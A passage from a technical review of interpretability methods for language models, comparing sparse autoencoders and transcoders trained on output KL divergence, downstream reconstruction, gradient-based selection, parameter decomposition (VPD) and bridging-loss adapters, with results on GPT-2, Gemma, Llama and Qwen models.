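| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

A live feature is one that activates at least once on 500,000 tokens. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the test text, so an increase of 0.145 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 4.3% to 3.7%. At this small increase in loss, the end-to-end SAE has 40% as many active features as the local SAE.

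At layer 6 and the same L0 (between 50 and 300), SAEs trained with either new loss had less than 45% of the local SAE's CE loss increase. The advantage was smaller near the end of the model. At layer 10, a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9 had a CE loss increase of 0.202, while a downstream SAE with an L0 of 70.2 had an increase of 0.144, or 71% as much.

Across the three layers Braun and colleagues tested, training a dictionary on the model's output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local SAE, so a fair comparison should give the local SAE more resources. They found that neither a dictionary of 76,800 features nor twice as much training text noticeably improved the local SAE.

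The downstream SAE uses fewer features partly because it drops distinctions that make little difference to the output. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "goes by", "led by", "killed by" and many other uses of "by", while the downstream SAE had broader features for "by" and "from". At layer 10, the local SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from the direction in which activations vary most, and the downstream SAE had only two features in that region. The downstream SAE reproduced this direction poorly after the first token, with a correlation of 0.26 between its input and output. To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component in that direction with its value from unrelated text. The predictions hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.01), and they changed less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variation.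 In this case, the local loss had led the SAE to represent information that the model barely uses.

The downstream SAE's features were at least as interpretable as the local SAE's. Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo explain about 200 features per SAE, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo use each explanation to predict where the feature would activate. At similar L0, the downstream and local SAEs scored the same within the margin of error. At similar CE loss increase, the downstream features scored higher at layers 2 and 6, but that comparison favors the downstream SAEs because the local SAEs had about twice as many active features. The published scores do not cover the pure end-to-end SAE. In a later blind test by Olmo and colleagues, three people rated the features of end-to-end TopK SAEs as slightly less interpretable than those of ordinary TopK SAEs.

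### Different activations behind the same predictions

Braun and colleagues saw a risk that an SAE trained with their method would reach the right predictions by activating parts of the frozen model that are inactive on ordinary text or serve another purpose there.

The loss can even favour a reconstruction that differs from the model's own activations. Suppose the residual stream holds $(a, 0)$ on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the sum of the two coordinates. An SAE feature could write $(ta, (1-t)a)$ for any $t$ and the predictions would match perfectly, so the KL term is the same for every $t$. The sparsity penalty, however, depends on the feature's activation. If the feature's write direction has length 1, its activation must equal the length of the vector it writes, which is $a$ for the correct vector but only about $0.71a$ for an even split, $(a/2, a/2)$. The even split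 therefore gets the lower loss, although the original model never uses the second coordinate.

The experiments found large differences of this kind. At a similar increase in CE loss, the pure end-to-end SAE had much higher reconstruction error than the local one at every later layer. It preserved the original model's predictions without preserving the intermediate activations that led to them.

Some of the error comes from shrinking the activations. Outside the first token, the local SAE's output at layer 6 was on average 0.92 times as long as the original activation, while the end-to-end SAE's was 0.31 times as long. At layer 10 the end-to-end figure was 0.15. The model still works with these shorter activations because it normalises the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. But the shrinking changes the computation by making each layer's contribution larger relative to the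 stream. If an activation of length 100 shrinks to 31 and the next layer adds a vector of length 20, that vector goes from 20% of the existing stream's length to 65%. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs looked much better, but the ranking stayed the same because these SAEs also got the activations' directions wrong.

The second piece of evidence is that two pure end-to-end SAEs, trained from different random seeds, learned quite different features. Two local SAEs learned similar ones, and so did two downstream SAEs. Braun and colleagues infer that many sets of features can produce the same output distribution through different computations. If so, a researcher cannot tell from the training result which set, if any, the model uses.

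This test is informative but limited, because it compares only the directions that features write to, one feature at a time. In the example above, a feature that writes $(a, 0)$ and one that writes $(a/2, a/2)$ could activate on the same tokens and still count as different. The test can also miss agreement between groups of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which fail to reappear under a new seed often belong to a small subspace that does reappear, and that each run divides this subspace differently. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for pure end-to-end SAEs.

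Passing the seed test is not strong evidence of faithfulness either, because the result for local SAEs depends heavily on the architecture. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a small model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs of this type are relatively stable across seeds, and that TopK SAEs are much less stable. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared under a second seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

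### What downstream reconstruction repairs

Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixes both problems. In the small example, writing $(ta, (1-t)a)$ now adds $2(1-t)^2a^2$ to the loss at each later layer that carries the vector forward unchanged, which pulls $t$ back towards 1. The loss now penalizes errors in the residual stream at each step, even when the final prediction is right. Training runs with different seeds therefore have much less room to settle on different solutions, and their features agree better.

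On GPT-2, the downstream SAE had almost the same reconstruction error in later layers as the local SAE, and kept nearly all of the end-to-end SAE's advantage in L0. It still reconstructed the activations at its own layer poorly. At layer 6, its output was 0.56 times as long as the original activation, and it reproduced the activation's direction only about as well as the pure end-to-end SAE did. Braun and colleagues tuned this loss only a little, and their $\beta$ was 50 times smaller at layer 10 than at layers 2 and 6. Their results may therefore understate how well the loss can work.

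Of the four levels of agreement, the downstream terms provide evidence for same activations, not just same outputs, but they do not test responses. If two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text, an SAE feature can still read the wrong one, as the replacement $g$ did in the earlier example, without increasing any loss term.

The downstream terms also do not determine how a correct vector is divided among features. At the repeated input, Olah's datapoint feature would reduce the number of active features while keeping the KL divergence and every downstream error at zero. A loss based on predictions may even lower the penalty for memorisation, because some of the errors that a datapoint feature causes on ordinary inputs will fall in directions that hardly affect the output.

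These problems are milder with one SAE than they would be with transcoders trained end-to-end across all layers, because every layer after the SAE is still the original model's.

### Is the loss optimising its own test?

Before end-to-end training, researchers commonly used the CE loss increase to judge SAEs. Those SAEs were trained only to reconstruct activations, not directly to preserve the model's predictions, so a low CE loss increase was partly independent evidence that an SAE had captured something real. End-to-end training optimises a closely related measure. By Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a low CE loss increase should be weaker evidence for SAEs trained this way.

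Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good answer if the aim is to find a short description that predicts the model's behaviour on ordinary text, which is close to how they define functional importance. It is weaker if the aim is to learn about the mechanism, because the CE loss increase is only indirect evidence of that, and their own pure end-to-end SAE improved on this measure while changing the path through the model. The downstream variant has the same difficulty, because a low downstream MSE is no longer independent evidence once it is part of the loss.

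Better evidence has to come from tests outside the training loss. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran one on the same layer 6 SAEs. For features that were inactive in a given text, they added each feature's write direction to the residual stream at increasing strengths and measured how much the predictions changed. If end-to-end training finds the features that matter most in the model's computation, adding their directions should have larger effects.

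Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the pure end-to-end features changed the model's predictions least. The downstream features had less effect than the local ones at low strengths and about the same effect at high strengths. Lee and Heimersheim were initially surprised by this. They suggest that end-to-end features spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that real activations seldom use. They also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more at the same L0. Also, the effect of activating a feature where it doesn't belong may be a poor guide to what it contributes where it does. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that training with a loss based on predictions automatically produces the features that most affect the model's output.

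They also stretched each SAE's reconstruction error to see how larger errors would change the predictions. For local SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for realistic random directions. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low up to a length of roughly 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. The end-to-end errors therefore lie in directions that are safe only up to a certain distance, which is a reason to be careful when using these SAEs in interventions that push the model far from its usual states.

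### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

Braun and colleagues had suggested that a local SAE could serve as a starting point for end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that this captures most of the benefit at a small part of the cost. He trained SAEs on MSE as usual and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run:

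$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}}$$

He recalculated $\alpha$ for every batch to keep the two terms the same size. For example, if the MSE is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.02, $\alpha$ is 100. Without this correction, one term could dominate the other, because the ratio between them ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. The total also stays at the scale of the original MSE, so an existing sparsity penalty needs little adjustment.

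The fine-tune reduced the CE loss increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features per SAE, it matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40, 80 or 160 features were active, but did worse with 20. It took about half the time of full end-to-end training, and the saving can be far larger because ordinary training can stop the model's forward pass at the chosen layer and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs on a middle layer end-to-end could multiply the compute needed to collect activations by up to 48.

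Karvonen describes his comparison method as end-to-end training in the style of Braun and colleagues, but his loss includes MSE at the SAE's own layer and has no terms for later layers. He also tried fine-tuning on KL alone. The validation loss was nearly the same as with KL and MSE together, but the MSE on the training data was significantly worse. This repeats on a larger model Braun and colleagues' finding that predictions can stay good even when the activations behind them are reconstructed poorly.

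His most informative result about faithfulness is that the benefits of different repairs overlap. He tried adding a small linear map or a small MLP after the SAE instead of fine-tuning it. Each gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning, but adding either to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further improvement. He also restricted the fine-tune to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weights, so that the changes to all 65,000 write directions had to lie in the same two-dimensional plane, and this still gave more than half of the benefit.

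Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on MSE share a simple error that many methods can correct. If he is right, much of the improvement in CE loss does not come from discovering better features, because a correction this small cannot give each feature its own new direction. This weakens, but does not refute, Braun and colleagues' inference that a local SAE's higher CE loss shows it has learned less important features. Karvonen ran these tests on a TopK SAE, and the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 may have had more room to improve, partly because an L1 penalty makes features activate too weakly.

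Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a finished SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model to work with it, using LoRA, a standard method that adds small low-rank changes to a model's weights. This closed 30–55% of the gap in cross-entropy. They also checked how far the activations strayed from the original model's. But even if the activations stay close, a researcher who studies the result is studying a model that has been changed to make up for the dictionary's errors. Adjusting the dictionary is therefore safer for explaining the original model. Karvonen found that his fine-tune of the dictionary also performed slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

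### Other tests of the features

Karvonen tested his SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tasks that measure how useful an SAE's features are for interpretability. Several of these tasks involve interventions. RAVEL, for example, tests whether changing a few features can change the country the model gives for a city without changing the language it gives. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether switching off selected features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

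For ReLU SAEs, the fine-tune substantially improved RAVEL scores and made individual features better detectors of known concepts, but it made spurious correlations harder to remove. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller. RAVEL scores got worse, and spurious correlations became easier to remove. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start did notably worse on several tasks, including RAVEL and the removal of spurious correlations, even though their CE loss was about the same as the fine-tuned SAEs'.

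Karvonen offers two explanations for the poor scores of full end-to-end training. The first is that a KL loss requires whole passages in order, so the examples in a batch resemble each other more than shuffled activations do. He tested this for the short fine-tune by raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 and saw only minor differences, which makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out for full training. The second is that end-to-end SAEs may be closer to the model's real computation, which may be too tangled to score well on the benchmark. The experiments do not favour this over the simpler explanation that the features are worse, and SAEBench cannot settle the question because it starts from concepts that people chose. Karvonen expected the fine-tune to help with attribution graphs by leaving less of the model's behaviour in their error terms, but he did not test any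 circuits.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for doubt, at a larger scale. The research organisation Transluce was developing an interpretability assistant that compresses a model's activations into 16 active concepts per token. The concepts stopped becoming more interpretable with additional training, so the researchers trained several SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B to find out why. SAEs with 50 active features trained on MSE kept improving up to 144 million tokens, while SAEs trained only on KL divergence levelled off at around 72 million.

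The KL-trained SAEs also covered fewer concepts as they trained on more data. Huang and colleagues measured coverage by how accurately single features could detect facts about a user, such as marital status. They suggest that the KL objective may be too easy, so it stops providing a useful signal once the SAE has captured the information used in the next few predictions. This fits the formula for $G$ above, since an error in a direction that rarely affects the predictions produces almost no gradient to correct it. The drop in coverage also qualifies the GPT-2 finding that output-based training does not reduce interpretability. However, that finding was for the downstream variant on a small model, and Huang and colleagues did not test downstream terms.

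### Choosing features by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues brought the model's output into training without putting it in the loss. Their gradient SAE still minimises reconstruction error, but it uses the model's gradients to decide which features may be active. Where a TopK SAE ranks features by activation alone, a gradient SAE keeps the $k$ features with the largest values of

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\big|\,d_i \cdot \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)\,\big|\right)$$

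where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes to and $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the model's next-token loss. The dot product estimates how quickly the loss would change if the feature became stronger. They set $\beta$, which is unrelated to the downstream weight above, to $10^5$. A feature with an activation of 5 and a derivative of $10^{-5}$ then scores 10, and a feature with an activation of 2 and a derivative of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ scores 14. The second feature wins, although an ordinary TopK SAE would have preferred the first. Features that lose receive no gradient on that token, so training gradually shapes the dictionary around directions that influence the loss.

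On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the CE loss slightly less. With 32 active features, 34% of their features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Gradient SAEs also increased the CE loss less than TopK SAEs on larger versions of GPT-2.

That advantage is hard to interpret because some of it could come from information that the model does not have when it makes its prediction. The selection rule uses the derivative of the next-token loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next, whereas an ordinary SAE uses only the activation. The rule takes the derivative's absolute value, so it does not simply pick features that favour the correct token, but its choice still depends on that token. The same activation can therefore produce different active features depending on the next token, which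 makes a feature harder to interpret as part of the model's state.

The steering tests avoid this problem because they use only the features' write directions. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues listed the tokens that its direction most directly promotes, added the direction to the residual stream, and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was over five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and unrelated tokens gained less. The researchers also considered whether their method had created unnaturally powerful features, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. The most influential features were about equally strong in both kinds of SAE, and the average increase was larger for gradient SAEs because fewer of their features had no effect. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds more of the naturally influential features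 instead of creating stronger ones.

This tests how the original model responds, which goes further than checking that outputs agree. However, it favours features that act directly on the next token. A feature that supplies an intermediate result to later layers, such as the grammatical features in the software licence example, might promote no particular token and so look useless. Olmo and colleagues also did not compare how the model responds with and without the SAE in place. They add that models may respond little to small changes around an ordinary activation but strongly to larger ones, which a gradient would miss.

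## Training all layers' transcoders on the output at once

An end-to-end SAE changes the residual stream at one layer, and the original model computes everything after it. Researchers can also replace every MLP with a transcoder and train all the transcoders together, using a single KL divergence on the model's final output. Attention and normalisation are then the only original parts left between the transcoders.

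When all layers' transcoders are trained on the final output, the loss has no separate term for each layer, so an error in one layer does not raise the loss if a later layer cancels it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained its single-layer transcoders jointly, but its loss was a sum of local reconstruction errors. Each term depended on one transcoder, so no transcoder could lower the loss by compensating for another's errors.

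Braun and colleagues tested for such cancellation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 paper on splitting up a model's weights. They trained transcoders for all four MLPs of a small language model on KL divergence, then varied how they inserted the transcoders.

### Three ways to insert the transcoders

With several transcoders in place, researchers have to choose what each encoder reads. Braun and colleagues define three protocols:

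- **Clean-input:** they replace all the MLPs, but each encoder reads the residual stream as the original model computed it.
- **Error-propagating:** they replace all the MLPs, and each encoder reads the stream that the earlier transcoders have already changed.
- **Single-layer:** they replace one MLP at a time, leave the others alone, and average the results over layers.

Take a model with two MLPs, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and ignore attention. The original computes $h_1 = x + m_1(x)$ and then $h_2 = h_1 + m_2(h_1)$. With transcoders $t_1$ and $t_2$, the first two protocols give

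$$\text{clean-input:} \quad \hat{h}_2 = x + t_1(x) + t_2(h_1)$$

$$\text{error-propagating:} \quad \hat{h}_1 = x + t_1(x), \qquad \hat{h}_2 = \hat{h}_1 + t_2(\hat{h}_1)$$

If $t_1$ and $t_2$ compute exactly what $m_1$ and $m_2$ compute, then $\hat{h}_1 = h_1$, so the propagated input equals the clean one. A perfectly faithful replacement therefore scores the same under all three protocols. An imperfect replacement will do worse with four layers replaced than with one, but if its errors are small, its scores under the clean-input and error-propagating protocols should be close.

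Transcoders that cancel each other's errors behave differently. Suppose both MLPs compute ReLU and the input is 1, so that $h_1 = 2$ and the correct output is 4. The table gives the output for three possible replacements:

| Replacement | Clean-input | Error-propagating | Only layer 1 replaced | Only layer 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$, $t_2 = \text{ReLU}(h)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
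| $t_1 = 0$, $t_2 = 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(h)$ | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| $t_1 = 0$, $t_2 = 3\,\text{ReLU}(h)$ | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The replacement in the second row reproduces the output exactly for every positive input under the clean-input protocol, although its first transcoder does nothing. The second transcoder writes 3 instead of 2, which makes up for the missing 1. The replacement in the third row does the same under the error-propagating protocol. Training on the output under either protocol gives the matching shortcut a KL divergence of 0, and the shortcut has one fewer active feature than the faithful replacement. Testing under a different protocol reveals the shortcut.

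### Good scores under one protocol only

The model in the experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the token embeddings. Braun and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large public text collection. Their transcoders used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, instead of the exact number for each token. They trained separate transcoders with 8, 16 and 32 active features per layer and tested each set under all three protocols. The table gives results for per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the layer they read from.

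| Trained | Tested | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6–2.2 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four inserted | 0.56–0.99 |

An increase of 0.18 in cross-entropy loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.6%, and an increase of 2.9 lowers it to less than 0.4%. The same transcoders therefore look excellent or useless depending on the input their encoders receive. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

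Braun and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with propagated errors learn both what each MLP computes and how to correct the systematic errors of the transcoders before them.

Unfamiliar inputs alone are unlikely to explain why the clean-input transcoders failed on distorted activations. They were trained only on clean activations, but so were the transcoders trained one at a time, which increased CE loss by at most 0.99 with all four inserted. The clean-input transcoders increased it by 2.9 or more. The main difference is that the clean-input transcoders were trained together.

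The good scores also suggest that the transcoders compensate for each other's errors. Replacing a single MLP with a transcoder trained alone increased the loss by 0.13–0.19. Four such increases add up to 0.52–0.76, not far below the 0.56–0.99 that Braun and colleagues measured with all four transcoders inserted. Replacing all four MLPs with the clean-input transcoders increased the loss by only 0.18, about as much as replacing one MLP with a transcoder trained alone. The clean-input protocol keeps errors from reaching later encoders, but the errors still add up in the residual stream unless something cancels them.

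Training would find this solution because a sparse transcoder always leaves some error, and later transcoders can partly predict that error from the activations they read. Correcting a predictable error lowers the KL divergence just as much as modelling the MLP better does.

Compensation would also distort an attribution graph. In the second row of the small example, the graph would show layer 1's features contributing nothing and layer 2's features contributing 3, although the MLPs actually contribute 1 and 2. The local replacement model would need an error term of +1 at the first layer and −1 at the second. These large errors cancel, so the output would match even without the error terms.

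None of the runs that Braun and colleagues list combines local reconstruction error with KL divergence. Adding a penalty on each layer's own error to the KL loss would rule out the shortcuts in the small example, since $t_1 = 0$ reconstructs the first MLP badly. For end-to-end SAEs, adding reconstruction terms at later layers removed most of the drift in the activations, so the results for pure KL training shouldn't be taken as evidence against every loss that includes the model's output.

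### Transcoders trained on the output vary more between seeds

Braun and colleagues also trained five versions of several dictionaries from different random seeds. To compare two versions, they matched each feature with the most similar one in the other version and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean every feature has an exact counterpart.

Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on local error and 0.44 when trained on KL divergence. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and 0.35, respectively. All these dictionaries had about 4,000 features per layer and 16 active ones.

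The drop from 0.81 to 0.44 cannot come from transcoders compensating for each other differently from run to run. The list of training runs shows that these per-layer transcoders were trained under the single-layer protocol, so each had only original MLPs around it and could not have adapted to another transcoder. The instability most likely has the same source as in end-to-end SAEs, where many different activations lead to the same predictions. Training transcoders one at a time therefore prevents compensation between them, but still allows each one to exploit the layers after it.

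Braun and colleagues are unsure how much these similarities matter. They argue that neural networks may train well because they have many good solutions, so a model might have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of parts. They would value faithfulness above agreement between seeds. This caution favours their own method, which scored about 0.5, but it is reasonable. A local loss gives each transcoder a target vector for every token, so repeated runs are likely to learn similar write directions, and this could happen just as well with features that memorise repeated text.

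### Splitting up the weights instead

The method that Braun and colleagues propose is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It does not train a new network to imitate the MLP. It splits each of the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and learns which pieces matter on which token:

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix that reads a single direction $v_c$ from its input and writes a single direction $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, just as a sparse dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions. $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, and a penalty keeps it small.

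A separate transformer reads the original model's activations and gives every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on every token. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training tests this by multiplying each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and running the model with the resulting weights. If a piece has an importance of 0.2, then $r_c = 0$ leaves 20% of it in place, $r_c = 0.5$ leaves 60%, and $r_c = 1$ leaves all of it. The leftover $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0.

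The loss compares the predictions of the original model with those of the altered one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{\text{random}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{\text{adversarial}} + \text{penalties}$$

The values $r_c$ are random in the first term, while in the second an optimiser chooses them to do as much damage as possible. Each training step applies the changes to only a random selection of the model's 24 weight matrices. Besides the penalty on $\Delta$, one penalty keeps the importances low, so that few pieces count as necessary, and another discourages pieces that are important very often, because such a piece may combine several unrelated functions. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 had some importance on a given token.

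The random and adversarial values matter because removing all the unimportant pieces together is too weak a test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together could call both unimportant. Removing just one changes the output by 3. VPD tries many combinations, and it can preserve the output in all of them only by marking both pieces as important.

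Compensating transcoders have the same weakness, because their errors cancel only while all of them are in place. Braun and colleagues deliberately leave the simple test out of VPD's training loss. They say that VPD could score almost perfectly on the test too if they included it, but that this would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

#### How stable VPD is

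When Braun and colleagues kept every piece with an importance above zero, VPD increased the CE loss by 0.32–0.42 across the three protocols. Clean-input transcoders with 16 active features did better under their own protocol, increasing the loss by 0.23 compared with VPD's 0.42. Braun and colleagues regard this as an expected drawback of faithfulness, since a replacement that has learned to correct a particular pattern of errors will beat one that has not.

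They give two reasons for the stability. First, VPD's training includes many partial removals, some of which resemble the clean-input and error-propagating protocols. Second, its pieces add up to the original weights and use the original nonlinearities, so any selection of them is part of the MLP's own computation rather than a new function that approximates it.

The experiment cannot separate these reasons. VPD trained on a mixture of conditions, while each set of transcoders trained on one. Transcoders that switched between protocols during training might be just as stable, and their stability would then be weak evidence that they contain the model's own parts. VPD also trained for much longer, on about 13 billion tokens judging by its batch size and number of steps, compared with 500 million for each set of transcoders.

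With VPD, keeping only the important pieces of a single MLP increased the loss by about as much as doing so for all four. Doing it for all 24 matrices, attention included, increased the loss by only 0.23. If errors simply added up, the loss would grow with the number of altered matrices. The evaluations may differ in ways that explain these results, but errors in different matrices could also be partly cancelling. In that case, VPD has a milder form of the problem it exposes in transcoders.

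#### How long the adversary searches

VPD still fails under long adversarial searches. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. The search can alter pieces only to the extent that VPD has marked them as unimportant, so altering some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can destroy the model's predictions.

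Braun and colleagues do not require complete robustness, because in a model with more circuits than neurons, inactive circuits still add a little noise. If half of 100 unused pieces each add 0.01 to some value and the other half each subtract 0.01, they cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the value by 0.5. Someone editing or studying the model is unlikely to pick that exact combination.

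To limit such fine-tuning, Braun and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of 128 passages. This makes the failure at 160 steps harder to dismiss, because removals that damage so many passages at once are less likely to exploit accidental noise in any one of them. They list the failure as a limitation and expect that better search methods during training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

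In their forum post, Braun and colleagues say that VPD compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders, which is a fair summary. Against locally trained transcoders, VPD had the smaller increase in CE loss at the same sparsity under each of three ways of counting active parts. When the transcoders were also trained on KL divergence, VPD lost that general advantage and kept only its advantage in stability. VPD's developers ran the comparison themselves, on one small model that they trained for the purpose. The model has only four MLPs, so one layer has few opportunities to correct another, and the results do not establish whether compensation becomes better or worse in a model with dozens of layers.

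The mismatch between protocols is stronger evidence than the ranking of methods because it comes from comparing transcoders with themselves. It doesn't depend on how VPD's pieces are counted or on how well its developers tuned the competing methods.

### Training on mixtures of original and replaced layers

If transcoders compensate for one another because the same ones always train together, one remedy is to vary which ones train together. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* with much larger models, although their transcoders had an easier task. They wanted to know what changes inside a language model when developers train it to reason at length before answering. Their main pair of models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model made from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

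An adapter is a transcoder that models the difference between the two models' MLPs. At each layer, Hu and colleagues keep the reasoning model's attention, put back the base model's MLP, and add a transcoder $T^\ell$ beside it:

$$\hat{h}'_\ell = \hat{h}_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^\ell_{\text{reasoning}}(\hat{h}_{\ell-1})$$

$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + \text{MLP}^\ell_{\text{base}}(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T^\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell)$$

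The training loss has four terms for accuracy and an L1 penalty for sparsity. The first term is the KL divergence at the output with every layer replaced, as in error-propagating training. The second is the squared error of the residual stream at every layer, relative to the squared length of the original vector. The other two are "bridging" losses, which use models that mix original and replaced layers. Hu and colleagues make one mixed model by replacing the layers up to a cutoff, and the other by replacing the layers after it. Both have to match the reasoning model's predictions. To save computation, each training step uses a single random cutoff.

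The idea comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a transformer with mostly zero weights together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary dense model. They aimed to make every path through a mixture of sparse and dense layers perform well.

The bridging losses directly penalise compensation. If the first few transcoders leave an error for later ones to correct, the original layers after the cutoff will not correct it, and the first bridging loss rises. If the later transcoders learn to correct errors that clean activations do not contain, the second bridging loss rises. In the earlier example with two ReLU layers, replacing only layer 1 gives 2 under both shortcuts, and replacing only layer 2 gives 5 or 8, depending on the shortcut. Both losses would therefore penalise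 both shortcuts.

However, the losses cover only a small fraction of the possible mixtures of original and replaced layers. A model with 28 layers has $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, such mixtures, and a single cutoff produces only 55 that contain a replaced layer. Hu and colleagues describe the method as a first-order approximation to training on all the mixtures.

#### Testing the mixtures

Hu and colleagues also tried replacing only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with all 28 layers replaced, and it fell steadily as they used fewer adapters. A second pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, also had its highest KL divergence with every layer replaced. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that each adapter approximates its own layer and does not rely on later ones to correct it. If the adapters compensated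 strongly for each other, replacing fewer layers would raise the KL divergence, as in the ReLU example, where replacing one layer does more harm than replacing both.

The single-layer results are the most informative of the three. The bridging losses train directly for replacing the first $k$ or the last $k$ layers, so good scores on those tests are partly a result of training on them. Replacing one layer in the middle of the model requires switching from the original layers to the adapter and back, and no training step included both switches.

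Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging losses. Its error in the residual stream stayed very low, but the KL divergence of the mixed models rose, most when the last $k$ layers were replaced. In that test, the first adapter after the cutoff receives clean activations, whereas in training it had always received activations from earlier adapters. The failure resembles the one Braun and colleagues found when they gave clean inputs to transcoders trained with propagated errors. It also suggests that matching the activations at every layer is not enough to make layers interchangeable, since the adapter's loss still included a term for matching them.

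The tests could still miss some compensation, because KL divergence reduces errors in many directions to a single number. If one layer's error is $(3, 1)$ and another's is $(3, -1)$, each has length about 3.2 and their sum has length 6. The total error grows as layers are added, as in the experiment, even though the errors cancel completely in the second coordinate. Hu and colleagues also did not report the full clean-input protocol, in which every adapter reads original activations at the same time.

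The larger reservation is that an adapter has little to do, because the base model's MLP still performs most of the computation. With base MLPs and no adapters, the model agreed with the reasoning model's top prediction on 71.5% of tokens. Even the sparsest adapters, with an average of 0.1 active features, raised this to 86.4%, and those with 10 active features reached 90.8%. Transcoders that replace a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active features. They leave larger errors, so correcting one another's errors could help more. Hu and colleagues did not train full transcoders with bridging losses, and the method's success on small differences is only indirect evidence that it would work for full transcoders.

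They did check their adapters against the reasoning model itself. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait", and Hu and colleagues traced this habit to 5,600 of the adapters' 229,000 features. Removing those features from the adapters cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. They then subtracted half of the same features' output from the original reasoning model, and its answers became shorter too, with some loss of accuracy. (Subtracting the full amount made the model incoherent.)

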